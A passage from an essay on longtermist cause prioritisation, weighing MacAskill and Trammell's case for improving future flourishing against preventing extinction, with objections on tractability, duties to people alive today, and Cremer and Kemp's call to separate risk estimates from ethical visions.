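MacAskill replied that the chance of an event by 2100 that meaningfully affected the long-term value of Earth-originating civilisation was above 50 per cent, though he accepted that the chance of one whose effects anyone could predict was lower. He also thought that, within the effective altruism and AI safety communities, perhaps 10 to 100 times as much money and skilled labour still went to AI safety as to preventing AI-enabled concentration of power, so some of the shift corrected an imbalance. In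 a survey he had run at a meeting on existential security that February, 16 people ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risk fifth. He warned that the sample was tiny and probably unrepresentative. The low ranking of biological risk is still striking, because a biological disaster is one of the more plausible ways for both people and intelligent life to disappear.

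Permanent effects are no use if nobody knows how to bring about good ones. In a post during the debate week, David Manheim argued that increasing the value of futures was not tractable. He commented in the *Discussion Thread* that there might be something meaningful to discuss if people had any tractable way of influencing future AI systems. This is a serious objection to plans for giving superintelligence good values, but it also counts against trying to align superintelligence so that it doesn't take over. If nobody can influence such systems, the remaining way to prevent a takeover is to stop anyone from building them.

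Several voters shared this doubt. A user called Buck thought that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction but much less tractable. Another participant asked for an example of work from 20 years ago that was aimed specifically at the future and still mattered. People with this doubt could accept the ratio of 36 and still work on preventing extinction, because the ratio doesn't measure how much one more person could achieve.

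MacAskill and Trammell agree that their case is weakest here. They guess that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival but 10 to 100 times less tractable, so the two factors roughly cancel. Taken literally, these guesses leave flourishing ahead by a factor of about 100 because of scale alone, yet MacAskill and Trammell conclude only that work on it is at least comparable in value. Their caution is sensible, because a single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, while rights for AI systems or rules for dividing up space would need laws and often treaties, and people may oppose changes that leave them worse off. Work in new areas may also take years to produce results, and advanced AI could arrive first.

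They reply that AI safety once seemed hopeless, even to them. There was almost nowhere to work on it until early research and new organisations made it a field people could usefully join. They suggest starting with small versions of the later problems, such as choosing the values of today's AI models or deciding who may mine asteroids. Choosing a model's values seems more promising, because researchers can observe how the model behaves but have no comparable way to check whether a rule about asteroids will affect how anyone uses other solar systems.

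### People alive today

A much simpler reason to prevent extinction is that nearly everyone alive wants to go on living. MacAskill acknowledges that special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival. Reducing the chance of a disaster that would soon kill everyone by 0.1 percentage points saves 8.3 million lives in expectation, even if we give the far future no weight.

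Machine successors make little difference to this argument. For the people it kills, an AI takeover is as bad as an equally deadly pandemic, whatever the machines achieve afterwards. The low probability of total extinction is no reason to relax, because what matters to people alive today is the chance that they will be killed or lose control of their lives, including in disasters that leave some survivors.

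The American government values preventing one death at about $10 million, based on what people will pay to reduce their own risk of dying. At that rate, a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a disaster that kills every American is worth $10,000 a person, or about $3.4 trillion for a population of 340 million. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect the country to spend that much, but they expect some of this demand for safety to lead to action as evidence of the danger grows. They think work on flourishing will stay neglected because hardly anyone has a similar personal stake in how people use distant solar systems.

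Fear of extinction has not yet created much political demand. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered American voters from May and June 2026. Of these voters, 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Work on survival may therefore stay more neglected than MacAskill and Trammell expect, which would make an extra person or dollar more useful there.

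Concern for actual people doesn't always favour preventing extinction, however. Michael St Jules sees no value in ensuring that future beings exist for their own sake, so for him preventing extinction mainly helps the billions who would otherwise die. But if humanity survives, the welfare of an astronomical number of beings may be at stake, and he gives them priority because there are so many. His conclusion depends on people being able to improve those distant lives, which Hutchinson and Manheim doubt. Someone who shares their doubts has good reason to help the living first.

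### Separating extinction from ideal futures

Preventing extinction also has support from a wider range of moral views than any plan for an ideal future. Tremlett voted partly for this reason, saying he knew of no other way of shaping the future that as many moral views recommend. He also said that visions of the future he would not have objected to a century ago would probably seem bad to him today.

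In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) respond to this kind of disagreement by proposing that researchers study the causes and likelihood of extinction and global catastrophe separately from two ethical questions: whether extinction would be bad, and what kind of society would be good. They argue that the field's most influential work mixes all of these together. They call its outlook the techno-utopian approach and trace it to three beliefs: that people should explore posthuman ways of living, that more happy lives make the world better, and that effects on the far future matter most.

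Few people seem to hold all three. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. They think it is risky for a field that concerns everybody to rely on this approach alone, though they don't take its unpopularity as proof that it is wrong.

Their best example is a society that lives sustainably and fairly on Earth for a billion years without major technological progress. Under Bostrom's definition, this is an existential catastrophe, as is a nuclear war that kills everyone, because neither future reaches technological maturity. Under the Surviving and Flourishing model, this society can also count as not surviving. If value is proportional to the resources a civilisation uses, people who stayed on Earth would achieve far less than a thousandth of what a civilisation spread across the galaxy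 could.

Researchers could separately estimate the chance that no humans remain, the chance that no intelligent life remains, and the chance that people permanently lose control, without first deciding how good each outcome would be. Someone who cares only about the human species and someone who would welcome conscious machines could then use the same estimates.

The separation can't be complete, because researchers still have to decide whether uploads are human and which dangers deserve study. Probabilities alone also aren't enough to choose between preventing a pandemic and improving an AI system's values. Cremer and Kemp want surveys and public deliberation to inform such choices, so that they don't depend on the moral views of a small group of researchers and donors.
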